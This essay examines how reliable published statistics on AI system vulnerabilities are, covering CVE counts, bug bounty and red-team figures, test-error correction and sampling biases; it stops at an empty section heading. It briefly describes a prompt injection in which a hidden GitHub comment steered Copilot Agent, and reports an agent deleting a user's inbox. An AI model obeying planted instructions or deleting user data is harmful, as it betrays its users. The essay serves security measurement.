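# How much to trust prevalence statistics about AI system vulnerabilities

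## What a vulnerability rate measures

A vulnerability rate measures how common a security weakness is in a group of computer systems, companies or attacks. Security companies, academic researchers and journalists now publish many of these rates for AI systems. An AI system here is a model together with the application, tools, data and ordinary software through which people use it. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make the system do something its owner or developer meant to prevent, such as handing over a customer's records or running a stranger's commands.

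Doubts about vulnerability statistics predate the AI boom. In *Buying Into the Bias*, Christey and Martin (2013), who maintained two well-known vulnerability databases, complained that analysts used whatever data was easy to get, often kept their methods to themselves, and produced statistics that made headlines and justified security budgets. An extra difficulty with AI is that people use the phrase "AI vulnerability" for four different things.

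### Four things under one name

Some AI vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model's behaviour. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes an example. The security researcher Aonan Guan hid instructions in a comment inside an issue (a task or bug report) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The comment did not appear on the displayed page, but when a developer assigned the issue to GitHub's Copilot Agent, an AI program that carries out coding tasks, the agent read the comment and followed its instructions.

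Other vulnerabilities are in the software around the model, such as the program that loads it, the server that connects it to a database, or the plug-in that lets it run commands. An attacker may be able to exploit these without fooling the model. The standard public catalogue of software flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and each numbered entry in it is called a CVE. The chip maker NVIDIA argues that a CVE for an individual model is usually the wrong scope, since the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) are less restrictive. They forbid organisations that assign CVE numbers from basing the decision solely on a product's use of AI, and their definition of a vulnerability covers behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Guan's hidden comment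 seems to fit that definition.

A coding assistant can also write a flawed program. If it writes an online shop with a login page that anyone can bypass, the shop has a vulnerability, even though it may contain no AI. AI models now also find flaws in software that people wrote long ago. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD. Both kinds of flaw can add entries to a vulnerability database for years without any AI system becoming less secure. The security of AI systems depends on how the models behave and on the software around them, so the vulnerabilities that matter for a rate are the ones in that behavior and software.

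Separating the kinds of AI vulnerability takes more than a keyword search for "AI", which would mix them. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to sort the CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into "non-AI", "AI supply chain" (roughly, flaws in the components of AI products) and "adversarial AI" (roughly, attacks on the models).

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. A bug bounty pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and whoever runs it decides what qualifies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists an Anthropic programme that paid up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak (one method that defeats a model's refusals across many requests) and a Google programme that accepted prompt attacks but excluded jailbreaks. The two programmes therefore disagreed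 on whether the same kind of discovery qualified. Analysts then often give a flaw a severity score, which combines how easily an attacker could exploit it with how much damage would follow. The most widely used scale, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10.

### Seven figures from one thousand systems

The Next Web's article on Guan's work also mentions an audit of nearly 4,000 add-ons for AI agents in a single marketplace, which found a security flaw in more than a third of them, and a review of studies in which attacks on coding agents succeeded more than 85% of the time. The first figure covers only that marketplace, and the second depends on how hard the attackers tried, so neither is the share of AI systems that are insecure.

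Suppose a country has exactly 1,000 customer-service assistants that run on language models, and a prompt injection can extract other customers' records from 50 of them. For two years nobody fixes anything or launches a new assistant, so the number stays at 50. In the first year, researchers report 10 of the 50. In the second year, more researchers join in, and they report 30 others and file 90 reports about unrelated flaws such as exposed servers. A red team picks 10 of the 50 vulnerable assistants and makes 20 attempts on each. Of the 200 attempts, 60 succeed, and 9 of the 10 assistants leak records at least once. In the second year, criminals steal records from two assistants.

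| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50 vulnerable assistants out of 1,000 | 5% |
| Count of reports | prompt injection reports in year two | 30 |
| Growth in reports | from 10 to 30 | +200% |
| Share of findings | 30 of 120 reports in year two | 25% |
| Attack success rate, by attempt | 60 of 200 attempts | 30% |
| Attack success rate, by goal | 9 of 10 assistants | 90% |
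| Rate of exploitation | 2 assistants out of 1,000 in year two | 0.2% |

Every number in the table is correct, but only the 5% measures how many assistants are vulnerable. Prevalence is the share of a defined population of systems that has a given vulnerability at a given time. If a figure doesn't specify the systems, the vulnerability and the time, it is probably not a prevalence figure.

The count and its growth track search effort, meaning how many people or tools looked for vulnerabilities, for how long and for what reward. In the invented country, reports tripled because more people looked. Real search effort is growing too. Microsoft paid bounties to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from 344 the year before, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*, and AI tools let each of them search faster. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held on this in July, Jerry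 Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the catalogue exists to name flaws, and that part of its growth comes from more organisations taking part. Systems could also be getting worse. A rising count fits either explanation, so telling which is right requires a measure of search effort.

A share of findings has a different defect, because it depends on how many unrelated problems researchers report. If researchers lose interest in exposed servers and file 30 unrelated reports instead of 90, while prompt injection reports stay at 30, prompt injection rises from 25% of findings to 50% even though the assistants haven't changed.

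In the example, the attack success rate is 30% or 90% depending on whether the red team counts attempts or goals, and on the attempt budget, which is the number of tries an attacker gets before the system is counted as having resisted. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the term "attack success rate" misleading because published rates usually give the share of attack goals met, not the share of attacks that worked. Neither figure gives any information about the other 990 assistants, because the red team chose ten that it knew to be vulnerable. Hand-picked targets are fine for showing that a failure can happen, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red teaming serves as this kind of "existence proof".

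Exploitation by real attackers is usually much rarer than the vulnerability. In *Measuring vs. Modeling*, Geer and Roytman (2013) matched vulnerabilities to attack traffic from thousands of organisations over one summer. They found observed breaches for about 2% of all the vulnerabilities, and for only about 3.5% of those with the top severity score of 10 on the version of the scale then current. The data are old and concern ordinary software, so the percentages should not be applied to AI agents in 2026. The gap seems to persist, though. At the CVE Program's forum, Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence said the number of disclosed vulnerabilities was growing significantly faster than the number that attackers use.

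### Denominators and sampling frames

Each percentage in the table has a denominator, the full set of systems, reports, attempts or organisations that it is a share of. In the invented case, the denominators are 1,000, 120, 200 and 10. Real publications often don't make the denominator clear. The security company Sophos has paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities out of 7,091 submissions to its public bounty programme, which is 19%. That figure is useful for deciding how many people should review submissions, but it doesn't measure the share of Sophos products with a flaw or the share of researchers who found one.

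The target quantity is the exact population value that a published figure is meant to estimate. For the assistants, it might be the share of all 1,000 that leak customer records to a prompt injection on 1 December. Someone who cannot test all 1,000 needs a sampling frame, a list from which to draw the ones to test. A random sample from a register of every assistant in the country can represent them all, within sampling error, but if the list includes only assistants that already appear in news stories, the sample represents only newsworthy assistants, however large it is.

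The CVE catalogue is a poor sampling frame for estimating what share of AI systems are vulnerable, because it lists flaws rather than systems and so omits systems without any. Its rules also advise against assigning CVE IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available, such as an assistant that a bank builds for its own staff.

### Errors in the test itself

In the example so far, we assumed that a tester can tell a vulnerable assistant from a sound one, but real tests make mistakes in both directions. A test's sensitivity is the share of real vulnerabilities it detects, and its false positive rate is the share of sound systems it wrongly flags.

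Suppose a scanner with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% examines all 1,000 assistants. It correctly flags 45 of the 50 vulnerable ones and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound ones, for a total of 140. Its owner therefore reports a rate of 14%, although the true rate is 5%. Fewer than a third of the flagged assistants (45 of 140) have the vulnerability.

The general rule follows from the same bookkeeping. A flagged system is either vulnerable and detected, or sound and wrongly flagged, and the two groups add up:

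observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

With the numbers above, the reported rate is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14. The larger term comes from false alarms. When a vulnerability is rare, there are so many sound systems that even a modest false positive rate produces more false alarms than real detections, and the reported rate is too high. When a vulnerability is very common, misses outnumber false alarms and the reported rate is too low. At a true rate of 95%, the same scanner would report 86%.

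Anyone who knows the two error rates can run the calculation backwards. Collecting the terms with the true rate on one side and dividing gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Here (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.04 ÷ 0.80 = 0.05, which is the 5% the example began with. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. They usually write it in terms of specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. Chouldechova and colleagues apply the same equation to automated judges that decide whether an attack on a model succeeded.

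*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example to show how much correcting for test error can change a prevalence estimate. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier validation study had put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its false positive rate at 3.1%. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, less than half the raw figure, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, because the validation study included only 32 people without the infection. Most publishers of AI vulnerability rates have probably done less validation than this.

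The correction fails if the sensitivity equals the false positive rate, because the formula then divides by zero. Such a test flags vulnerable and sound systems equally often, so its results contain no information about the true rate. A test that barely beats chance is almost as bad, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 50%, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

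The formula can also give impossible results. If the scanner had flagged 8% of the assistants, the corrected rate would be minus 2.5%. Edwards and colleagues read such a result as a sign that the assumed error rates do not fit the data, though in a small sample chance can also produce it. Some analysts replace a negative estimate with zero, as in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*. This avoids reporting an impossible rate but may hide a problem with the assumed error rates.

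More often, the problem will be that the error rates were measured elsewhere. A vendor may measure a scanner's errors on textbook examples and then run it on live systems, where it behaves differently. With the same observed rate of 14% and sensitivity of 90%, the true rate is 10.6% if the false positive rate on live systems is 5% instead of 10%, and 1.3% if it is 13%. An error in the sensitivity matters less here, since using 70% instead of 90% only moves the estimate from 5% to 6.7%. For rare vulnerabilities, the false positive rate is therefore the number to ask for first. Measuring a trend also requires constant error rates. If the vendor improves the scanner between two surveys and halves its false positive rate to 5%, the observed rate drops from 14% to about 9% even though the assistants haven't changed.

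A measured rate cannot be corrected for a check's errors if the check never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The automated check that could block a release flagged none of 100 test conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in the same conversations, mostly faults of quality such as losing track of a shopping cart. The check reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so its sensitivity to these defects and its false positive rate were both zero, and the correction formula gives zero divided by zero. The same arithmetic applies to security, so a scan that reports no vulnerabilities may not have tested for the kind that were present.

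### Four biases on the way to a statistic

The correction accounts for mistakes in a test, but not for systems that nobody tested or findings that nobody published. Both omissions affect most public figures about vulnerabilities. Christey and Martin traced how a vulnerability gets into a database. A researcher picks a piece of software, examines it with particular skills and tools, finds something, and decides whether to tell the vendor or the public. Database staff may then miss the disclosure or reject it. Christey and Martin named four biases that enter during this process.

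Selection bias arises from what people choose to study and how they study it. OpenClaw is a popular open-source AI agent that many users allow into their email, calendars and files. The security company AISLE ran its own AI tool on the code for a couple of weeks and found 15 of the 73 vulnerabilities then disclosed for the project, so one company's decision produced about a fifth of the public record. An obscure agent with equally bad code and no auditors would have no disclosed vulnerabilities. Christey and Martin saw the same effect in 2008, when a single researcher with a simple method caused a spike in reports of symlink flaws, which involve shortcuts that point from one file to another.

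Publication bias concerns which findings reach the public, and in how much detail. Guan showed that prompt injection could steal passwords and access keys through AI agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Anthropic paid a bounty of $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum, but The Next Web reported that none of them issued a public advisory or a CVE. A count of CVEs would have missed all of these confirmed vulnerabilities. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that Anthropic did assign a CVE to a later flaw in its agent Claude Code. Sometimes a CVE is missing only because of a backlog, and IBM describes OpenClaw disclosures arriving faster than anyone could number them. Unpublished vulnerabilities make the measured prevalence too low, and if vendors later disclose more, the measured growth rate will be too high.

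Abstraction bias is Christey and Martin's term for differences in what counts as one vulnerability. The same ten flaws can get a single identifier in one database and ten in another. An AI example is the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* traces a way of running unwanted commands to one design choice in the protocol, and lists ten CVE entries for products that inherited it (nine distinct numbers, since two products share one). Anthropic declined to change the design, called the behaviour "expected", and held that developers should clean up the input. Under the CVE Program's current rules, if there is a secure way to use a specification, every known vulnerable product that uses it gets its own number. If there is no secure way, they all share one.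 Anthropic's position that developers can use the protocol safely therefore leads to many entries, where a finding that the protocol has no secure use would have led to one.

Measurement bias covers errors in checking, describing and scoring a flaw. GitHub first dismissed Guan's report about Copilot as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", and later paid for it. A tally of valid reports would have excluded the flaw until GitHub changed its mind. The opposite error, counting a flaw that doesn't exist, is now common too. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes a surge of inaccurate or fabricated AI-written reports that led some companies to suspend their programmes. Any that a reviewer mistakenly accepts count as vulnerabilities. Severity scores tend to be too high because, as Christey and Martin observed, analysts frequently score a vague report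 for the worst possible impact.

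## Counts of AI vulnerabilities in public databases

The easiest way to get a statistic about AI security is to download the CVE catalogue, pick out the entries about AI and count them by year. The count depends on which flaws are recorded in the catalogue and which entries the analyst classifies as being about AI.

### From a discovery to a CVE entry

Suppose a researcher finds that an open-source AI agent runs any command hidden in a web page. The researcher must report this flaw before it can become a CVE entry. A criminal who found it would keep it secret, and a company that found it in its own code before release would normally fix it without reporting it. Some legitimate researchers also keep flaws secret. Christey and Martin mention one who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, then started a business and kept new findings private as a competitive advantage.

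A CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation authorised by the CVE Program, then has to issue a number. Many of these authorities are suppliers that number the flaws in their own products. If the agent's maintainers are not an authority, they can request a number from MITRE, an American non-profit that acts as an authority of last resort. MITRE also accepts a request from the researcher if the maintainers refuse to make one or do not answer, as long as the claim is valid and nobody has filed it before.

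At the CVE Program's forum in July, Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said overloaded suppliers struggle to confirm reported flaws on schedule. AI tools also find flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the CVE number.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to search software for flaws, shows how many findings the catalogue can lack at a given moment. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, followed the project's results for VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings in May 2026, and its public ledger of disclosures had 1,611 entries. Garrity could trace only 126 published CVEs, about 0.5% of the findings. Some of the rest are probably duplicates, false alarms or flaws awaiting a fix, but Garrity gives no breakdown. More than 150 had passed Anthropic's own disclosure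 deadline without any new publication.

A published entry next goes into the National Vulnerability Database, which the US standards agency NIST runs. NIST staff previously tried to "enrich" every entry with a severity score and a list of affected products. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has automatically enriched only three groups of flaws: those in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, those in software the federal government uses, and those in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical (The Hacker News, 2026). Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST enriched roughly 42,000 entries in 2025 and considered that pace unsustainable, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026).

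The other entries stay in the database, and the authority that issued the number may supply its own score. But a flaw in an open-source agent used mostly by hobbyists could easily fall outside all three groups. An analyst who finds AI entries through NIST's product lists would then miss it, even though it has a CVE number.

### Which AI weaknesses qualify

The hidden-command flaw in the example should qualify for a CVE number, because it lets a stranger control someone else's computer. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, advise against treating a way around "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The filters that AI companies use to catch jailbreaks and prompt injections seem to be inherently imperfect in this sense,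 since nobody expects them to catch everything. If so, a jailbreak that gets past a filter would normally get no CVE number, however much harm it allows.

Each authority that assigns CVE numbers has to judge for itself which AI flaws qualify. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, its AI working group has drafted a playbook on when prompt injection and flaws in how model files are loaded should get CVE numbers. The group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves. A count of CVEs will therefore mostly reflect flaws in the software around models, even if the playbook makes authorities more consistent.

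The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* could also raise the totals. Under it, leading AI companies would assign CVE numbers to some of the flaws that their own systems discover. Each flaw would need reproducible evidence, human validation, a check for duplicates and meaningful real-world relevance. If a product's supplier is not a CNA, the AI company could publish an entry after 72 hours, as long as no other CNA had done so. If even a tenth of the Glasswing findings were numbered this way, they would add about 2,300 entries, more than all the AI-related CVEs that Trend Micro counted for 2025. Most of these entries would probably concern ordinary software, but they would still change AI's share of the total.

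### Picking out the AI entries

The security company Trend Micro published one of the most detailed counts, *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues. It found 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 2,130 were from 2025, up 34.6% from 1,583 in 2024. The total number of CVEs rose 17.9% over the same period, so AI's share grew, reaching 4.42% in 2025.

An analyst can find AI entries in three main ways. A keyword search picks up entries whose text contains terms such as "LLM", so it misses an AI product whose entry describes only a faulty login page. Matching entries against a list of AI products catches that one but misses products too new to be listed. A classifier, usually a language model, labels each entry as AI-related or not based on its description.

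Girnus and colleagues combined two of these methods. They selected entries with a keyword filter, then used a language model to check them and sort them into eight overlapping subcategories. The model can remove false alarms, but it can't recover entries that the keywords missed. The report gives no error rates for either step, and small errors matter because about 46,000 of the CVEs from 2025 are not about AI. If the whole process wrongly labelled 1% of those as AI-related, it would produce 460 false entries, more than a fifth of the 2,130.

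The Model Context Protocol subcategory has 102 entries, with 95 from 2025 and none from 2024. The other seven would have to date from 2023 or earlier, but Anthropic only released the protocol in November 2024. Either the classifier mislabelled some entries or the yearly figures are wrong.

The choice of what to include affects the total much more. "GPU and AI hardware" accounts for 3,127 of the entries, or 51.4%. GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models, but they also draw the graphics in video games. The subcategory includes Nvidia's drivers, the software that operates the chips. A driver flaw may matter a great deal to an AI company, but it may also affect a gaming computer. Without this subcategory, Trend Micro's total falls to 2,959.

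The choice changes the growth rate as well:

| Entries counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight subcategories | 1,583 | 2,130 | 34.6% |
| LLM tools and applications | 419 | 756 | 80.4% |
| Agentic AI | 74 | 263 | 255.4% |

All four growth rates come from the same database and classifier, but a writer can make the trend look alarming by quoting the last row or calmer by quoting the 21.6% growth in GPU and hardware entries.

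### What the growth rate leaves out

Growth in AI entries slowed in 2025, according to Girnus and colleagues' own yearly figures, although they describe the rise as "sustained acceleration". Entries rose 129% from 2023 to 2024, from 692 to 1,583, and 34.6% in 2025. The 2025 increase was also smaller in absolute terms (547 entries, against 891 in 2024), and AI's share of all CVEs rose by 0.55 percentage points, compared with 1.52 the year before.

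The comparison with all CVEs is useful but limited. If the whole catalogue grew 17.9% because more organisations were issuing numbers, AI's faster growth must have some further cause, which could be worse security, more researchers looking at AI, or more AI products. If the number of AI products doubled in 2025, the number of entries per product fell by about a third. Trend Micro's count doesn't include the number of products or installations, so it can't be used to rule this out.

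The entries also don't record what attackers are doing. A CVE entry usually exists because a researcher or supplier disclosed a flaw, so the shift from hardware to applications shows where those people found flaws. Girnus and colleagues interpret the shift as a sign that "attackers are following AI adoption into production", but attackers may or may not have gone to the same places.

AI's share of CVEs will be harder to interpret in 2026 because the number of other CVEs is growing so quickly. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), Jerry Gamblin forecast 70,135 CVEs for 2026, 45.6% more than in 2025. Trend Micro forecast between 2,800 and 3,600 AI CVEs. Together, these forecasts would put AI's share between 4.0% and 5.1%, so the share could fall even if the number of AI vulnerabilities reaches a record.

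### Two severity figures from the same entries

Girnus and colleagues count 1,593 AI vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, meaning a CVSS score of at least 7. They report the share both as nearly half (48.9%) of the 3,257 entries that have a score and as 26.2% of all 6,086 entries.

The 48.9% is a fair estimate for the whole set only if the 2,829 unscored entries resemble the scored ones. The 26.2% counts every unscored entry as mild. If they were all severe, the share would be 72.7%, so without further information the true figure could be anywhere between 26.2% and 72.7%. At one point the paper mistakenly gives 26.2% as the share of *scored* entries, when it is the share of all entries.

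The same problem affects their comparison of subcategories. They report that 46.5% of AI supply chain entries are severe, compared with 18% of GPU and hardware entries, and attribute the difference to product maturity. Since every subcategory's figure is below 48.9%, the denominators almost certainly include unscored entries. GPU flaws may be milder, but the 18% figure could also be low because few of those entries had scores.

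NIST's new policy could increase this uncertainty. If fewer entries get scores and NIST prioritizes flaws that attackers already use, the scored entries will probably be more serious than the unscored ones. The share of scored entries rated severe could then rise even if the vulnerabilities themselves don't change.

Only 664 of the 6,086 entries have a weakness type. The most common type is cross-site scripting, an old flaw in which an attacker gets a website to run code in a visitor's browser. MITRE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024), the standard list of types, has had a class for prompt injection since 2024, but that class does not appear in Trend Micro's top ten. The tenth type has 19 entries, so at most 19 of the 664 can have the prompt injection label. Authorities may have filed other prompt injections under older labels such as command injection. Someone who relied on this ranking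 would conclude that AI systems mainly have ordinary web flaws, partly because the list was built to name those flaws.

### Kaspersky's tenfold rise

Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026) reports a much faster rise. The Russian security company recorded 935 vulnerabilities in AI and LLM services in the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025. The announcement describes this as a surge in the first half of the year, but the figure compares only two quarters, so one unusually quiet or busy quarter could change the result a lot.

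Kaspersky's definition is narrower than Trend Micro's. The count in its *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026) covers "LLMs, AI tools, and plugins with similar functionality". The data come from the company's own knowledge base, which combines the CVE catalogue, the Russian BDU database and GitHub advisories, so some of the 935 vulnerabilities may not be CVEs. Kaspersky does not explain how it decides that a product is an AI tool.

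Kaspersky's tenfold rise to 935 implies a starting point of about 94. Trend Micro averaged more than 530 per quarter in 2025, and 189 in its subcategory for LLM tools alone, so the two companies were counting very different things. Kaspersky's low starting point also makes its growth look steeper. The same increase of 841 entries would have been a rise of about 160% from Trend Micro's average.

One product, OpenClaw, had more than 200 CVEs in the quarter. If Kaspersky's total includes them all, they make up over a fifth of it. But they don't explain most of the increase, because the total would still have risen nearly eightfold without them.

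Kaspersky also reported that critical vulnerabilities had increased almost fivefold, to 119. Since the total increased tenfold, the critical share must have roughly halved, from about a quarter to 13%. The extra flaws were on average less severe. Kaspersky describes one that let users of the chat interface Open WebUI pin and unpin messages they were only supposed to read. A simple count gives this flaw the same weight as one that gives an attacker control of a whole server.

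Kaspersky concludes from its data that the developers of AI tools care more about adding functions than about security. That may well be true, but the count is weak evidence for it. Kaspersky attributes the surge in vulnerabilities across all software to the growing use of AI both to find flaws and to write code, and a count cannot show how much of the surge comes from each.

### How search effort moves the counts

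A single researcher caused the August 2008 spike in symlink disclosures. It stood out in ten years of data and would have looked like a crisis to anyone who plotted symlink flaws by year. Trend Micro's data have a similar spike in 2021, when Google's audits of its machine learning library TensorFlow helped push AI entries from 194 to 539. Girnus and colleagues call that spike "artificial", but they regard the growth in 2025 as real because it spread across many kinds of product.

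That argument works against a single audit as the explanation, but less well if researchers everywhere have better tools, since entries would then rise in many categories at once. Interest in AI products was also growing. In 2025 the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin included an AI infrastructure category for the first time. Girnus and colleagues expect this to lead to more reports, because reports have typically surged after the contest added a category.

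Bug bounty figures from Wordfence, which protects WordPress sites, suggest how fast AI tools are spreading. According to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of reports whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% in the first full week of tracking, in late 2025, to about 66% by spring. The number of reports had risen 453% since October. Researchers reported their own AI use, but Wordfence pays the same either way, so they had little reason to lie.

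AI assistance probably doesn't explain all of the growth even there. Reports without declared AI use also grew a lot, since they made up a third of a volume 5.5 times the October total, which is nearly twice that total. Either some researchers did not mention their tools, or more people were looking for vulnerabilities. Both would increase the number of entries without WordPress becoming any less secure.

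If the extra entries came mainly from better searching, attackers won't necessarily exploit more vulnerabilities. Garrity's figures fit this so far. Published CVEs rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited rose 10%, to 495. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that high and critical CVEs doubled in a year to 8,539 in the second quarter, while the number newly exploited stayed at about 40.

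Garrity also looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI tools, most of them presumably in ordinary software. Attackers had exploited 14 of these, or 1.3%. Garrity compares this with 1.4% for all vulnerabilities and sees no sign that flaws found with AI are especially likely to be exploited.

The two rates measure slightly different things, though. The 1.3% is the exploited share of a fixed set of vulnerabilities. The 1.4% is the number of vulnerabilities that became known as exploited in those six months, divided by the number of CVEs published in the same period. Some of those exploited vulnerabilities were old; in the longer edition, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year. Many of the 1,061 are recent, so attackers have had less time to use them, and the 1.3% will probably rise.

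Even counts of exploited vulnerabilities depend partly on who keeps the records. Garrity links a jump in exploited CVEs from 2024 onwards to three companies, including Wordfence, that began issuing many more CVE numbers for WordPress plug-ins. Attackers may already have been exploiting those plug-ins before then.

### Incidents without a CVE number

Counts rise when people search more, but the catalogue also leaves out serious problems. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists major AI security incidents each quarter. Its list for the first quarter of 2026 has eight, and only one of them has a CVE number in the summary by Claw Times (2026). In that incident, attackers used a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, to run their own code.

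This does not mean that the catalogue misses seven eighths of AI vulnerabilities. In the largest incident, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into Mexican government agencies and expose about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. The AI was the attackers' tool, so a count of vulnerable AI systems should exclude this incident. In another incident, an OpenClaw agent deleted the emails in a user's inbox, apparently without any attacker.

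Two of the other cases look like real omissions. An attacker could use hidden instructions to extract data through the AI features of Grafana, a program for monitoring computer systems. An AI agent on Google's Vertex AI platform had such broad default permissions that it could reach sensitive data and extract credentials, according to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*. Under the CVE rules, authorities should count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but they can use their judgement, especially where the supplier has documented the settings well. A cloud provider can often fix its own service without customers installing anything, which removes one practical reason to publish a CVE number.

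OWASP chose the incidents on its list for their importance and describes the list as "not designed to be an exhaustive report". The proportion of these incidents with a CVE number is therefore a poor estimate of how much the CVE catalogue misses. A proper estimate would require drawing a random sample from a defined set of confirmed AI vulnerabilities and checking how many have CVE entries.

### Using a database count

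A CVE entry is most useful to someone who runs the affected product. VulnCheck saw attackers exploit two CVEs in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI workflows, to get into servers, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. A company that keeps a list of its software can use the CVE numbers to find and update its affected installations. It should not wait for an official warning, because neither flaw was in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities when Garrity wrote. VulnCheck knew of 28 exploited vulnerabilities in AI products from the first half of 2026, few enough for a security team to check one by one.

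Developers can also use the entries to decide what to test. More than 60% of the flaws that Trend Micro lists for Model Context Protocol servers involve command or code injection, so developers of these servers have good reason to test for it first. The percentage may not hold for all servers, but the entries show that the mistake is common among the servers researchers have examined.

Total counts are a reasonable measure of workload. The 263% rise in submissions was the right number to cite when NIST cut back its enrichment, because staff have to process submissions regardless of why they increased. It would be a poor measure of how much less secure software had become.

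Ranking products is among the worst uses of vulnerability counts. Kaspersky lists the AI projects with the most published vulnerabilities, and OpenClaw's 200 entries in one quarter would put almost any project near the top. But the number of entries also depends on how many people audited the code, so a company that chooses a rival with no entries might be choosing a product nobody has checked.

A count of entries also does not measure prevalence, even for a single well-documented flaw. The entries for Langflow identify the vulnerable versions, but they do not record how many organisations run Langflow or how many of those have installed the fix.

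## Bug bounty and penetration test figures

Many of the flaws listed in public databases were first found through a bug bounty or a penetration test, and the companies that organise these publish their own statistics. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, is the source of some of the most quoted growth figures for AI vulnerabilities.

### How a bounty figure arises

Researchers have little reason to examine a bank's customer-service assistant until the bank puts it in scope, which means adding it to the list of systems that outsiders may attack for a reward. In HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), programmes that had updated their scope in the past six months received more than four times as many submissions as programmes whose last update was more than 18 months old. Customers who keep their scope current may also pay better and answer faster, so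 scope probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, if hundreds of customers add AI products in the same year, reports of AI vulnerabilities will rise even if the products are no weaker than before.

The bank then sets its rewards, say $5,000 for extracting another customer's records and nothing for making the assistant swear. Researchers compare this offer with those of the other programmes on the platform, of which there were more than 1,950 in 2025. Ten of those programmes paid $21.6 million of the year's $81 million in bounties. If no researcher chooses to test the bank's assistant, the bank receives no reports that year, however vulnerable the assistant is.

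When five researchers report the same flaw, the programme normally keeps the first report and closes the others as duplicates. This is sensible for counting flaws, but it discards the overlap between independent finds, which can help estimate how many flaws remain. Removing duplicates within one programme also doesn't stop other programmes from counting the same flaw. If forty banks use the same supplier's assistant, one flaw can produce forty valid reports.

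Finally, someone has to decide whether the report is valid. HackerOne's director of triage, Jewel Timpe, says in *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* that a human always has to ask, "Is this real?" The bank may also reject a real weakness because it considers the behaviour expected, and it saves money by doing so. Accepted reports then get a category, but labelling practices change over time. Valid reports of "improper authorization" fell 9% in 2025, while two closely related categories rose 18% and 29%. HackerOne attributes the fall to more precise labelling and warns against treating it as an improvement in security.

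A count of valid reports understates the number of flaws because it omits those that were out of scope, unattractive to researchers or rejected. Growth in the count is more likely to overstate growth in the number of flaws, at least while customers are adding AI products and paying more for flaws in them.

### Reports per programme in 2025

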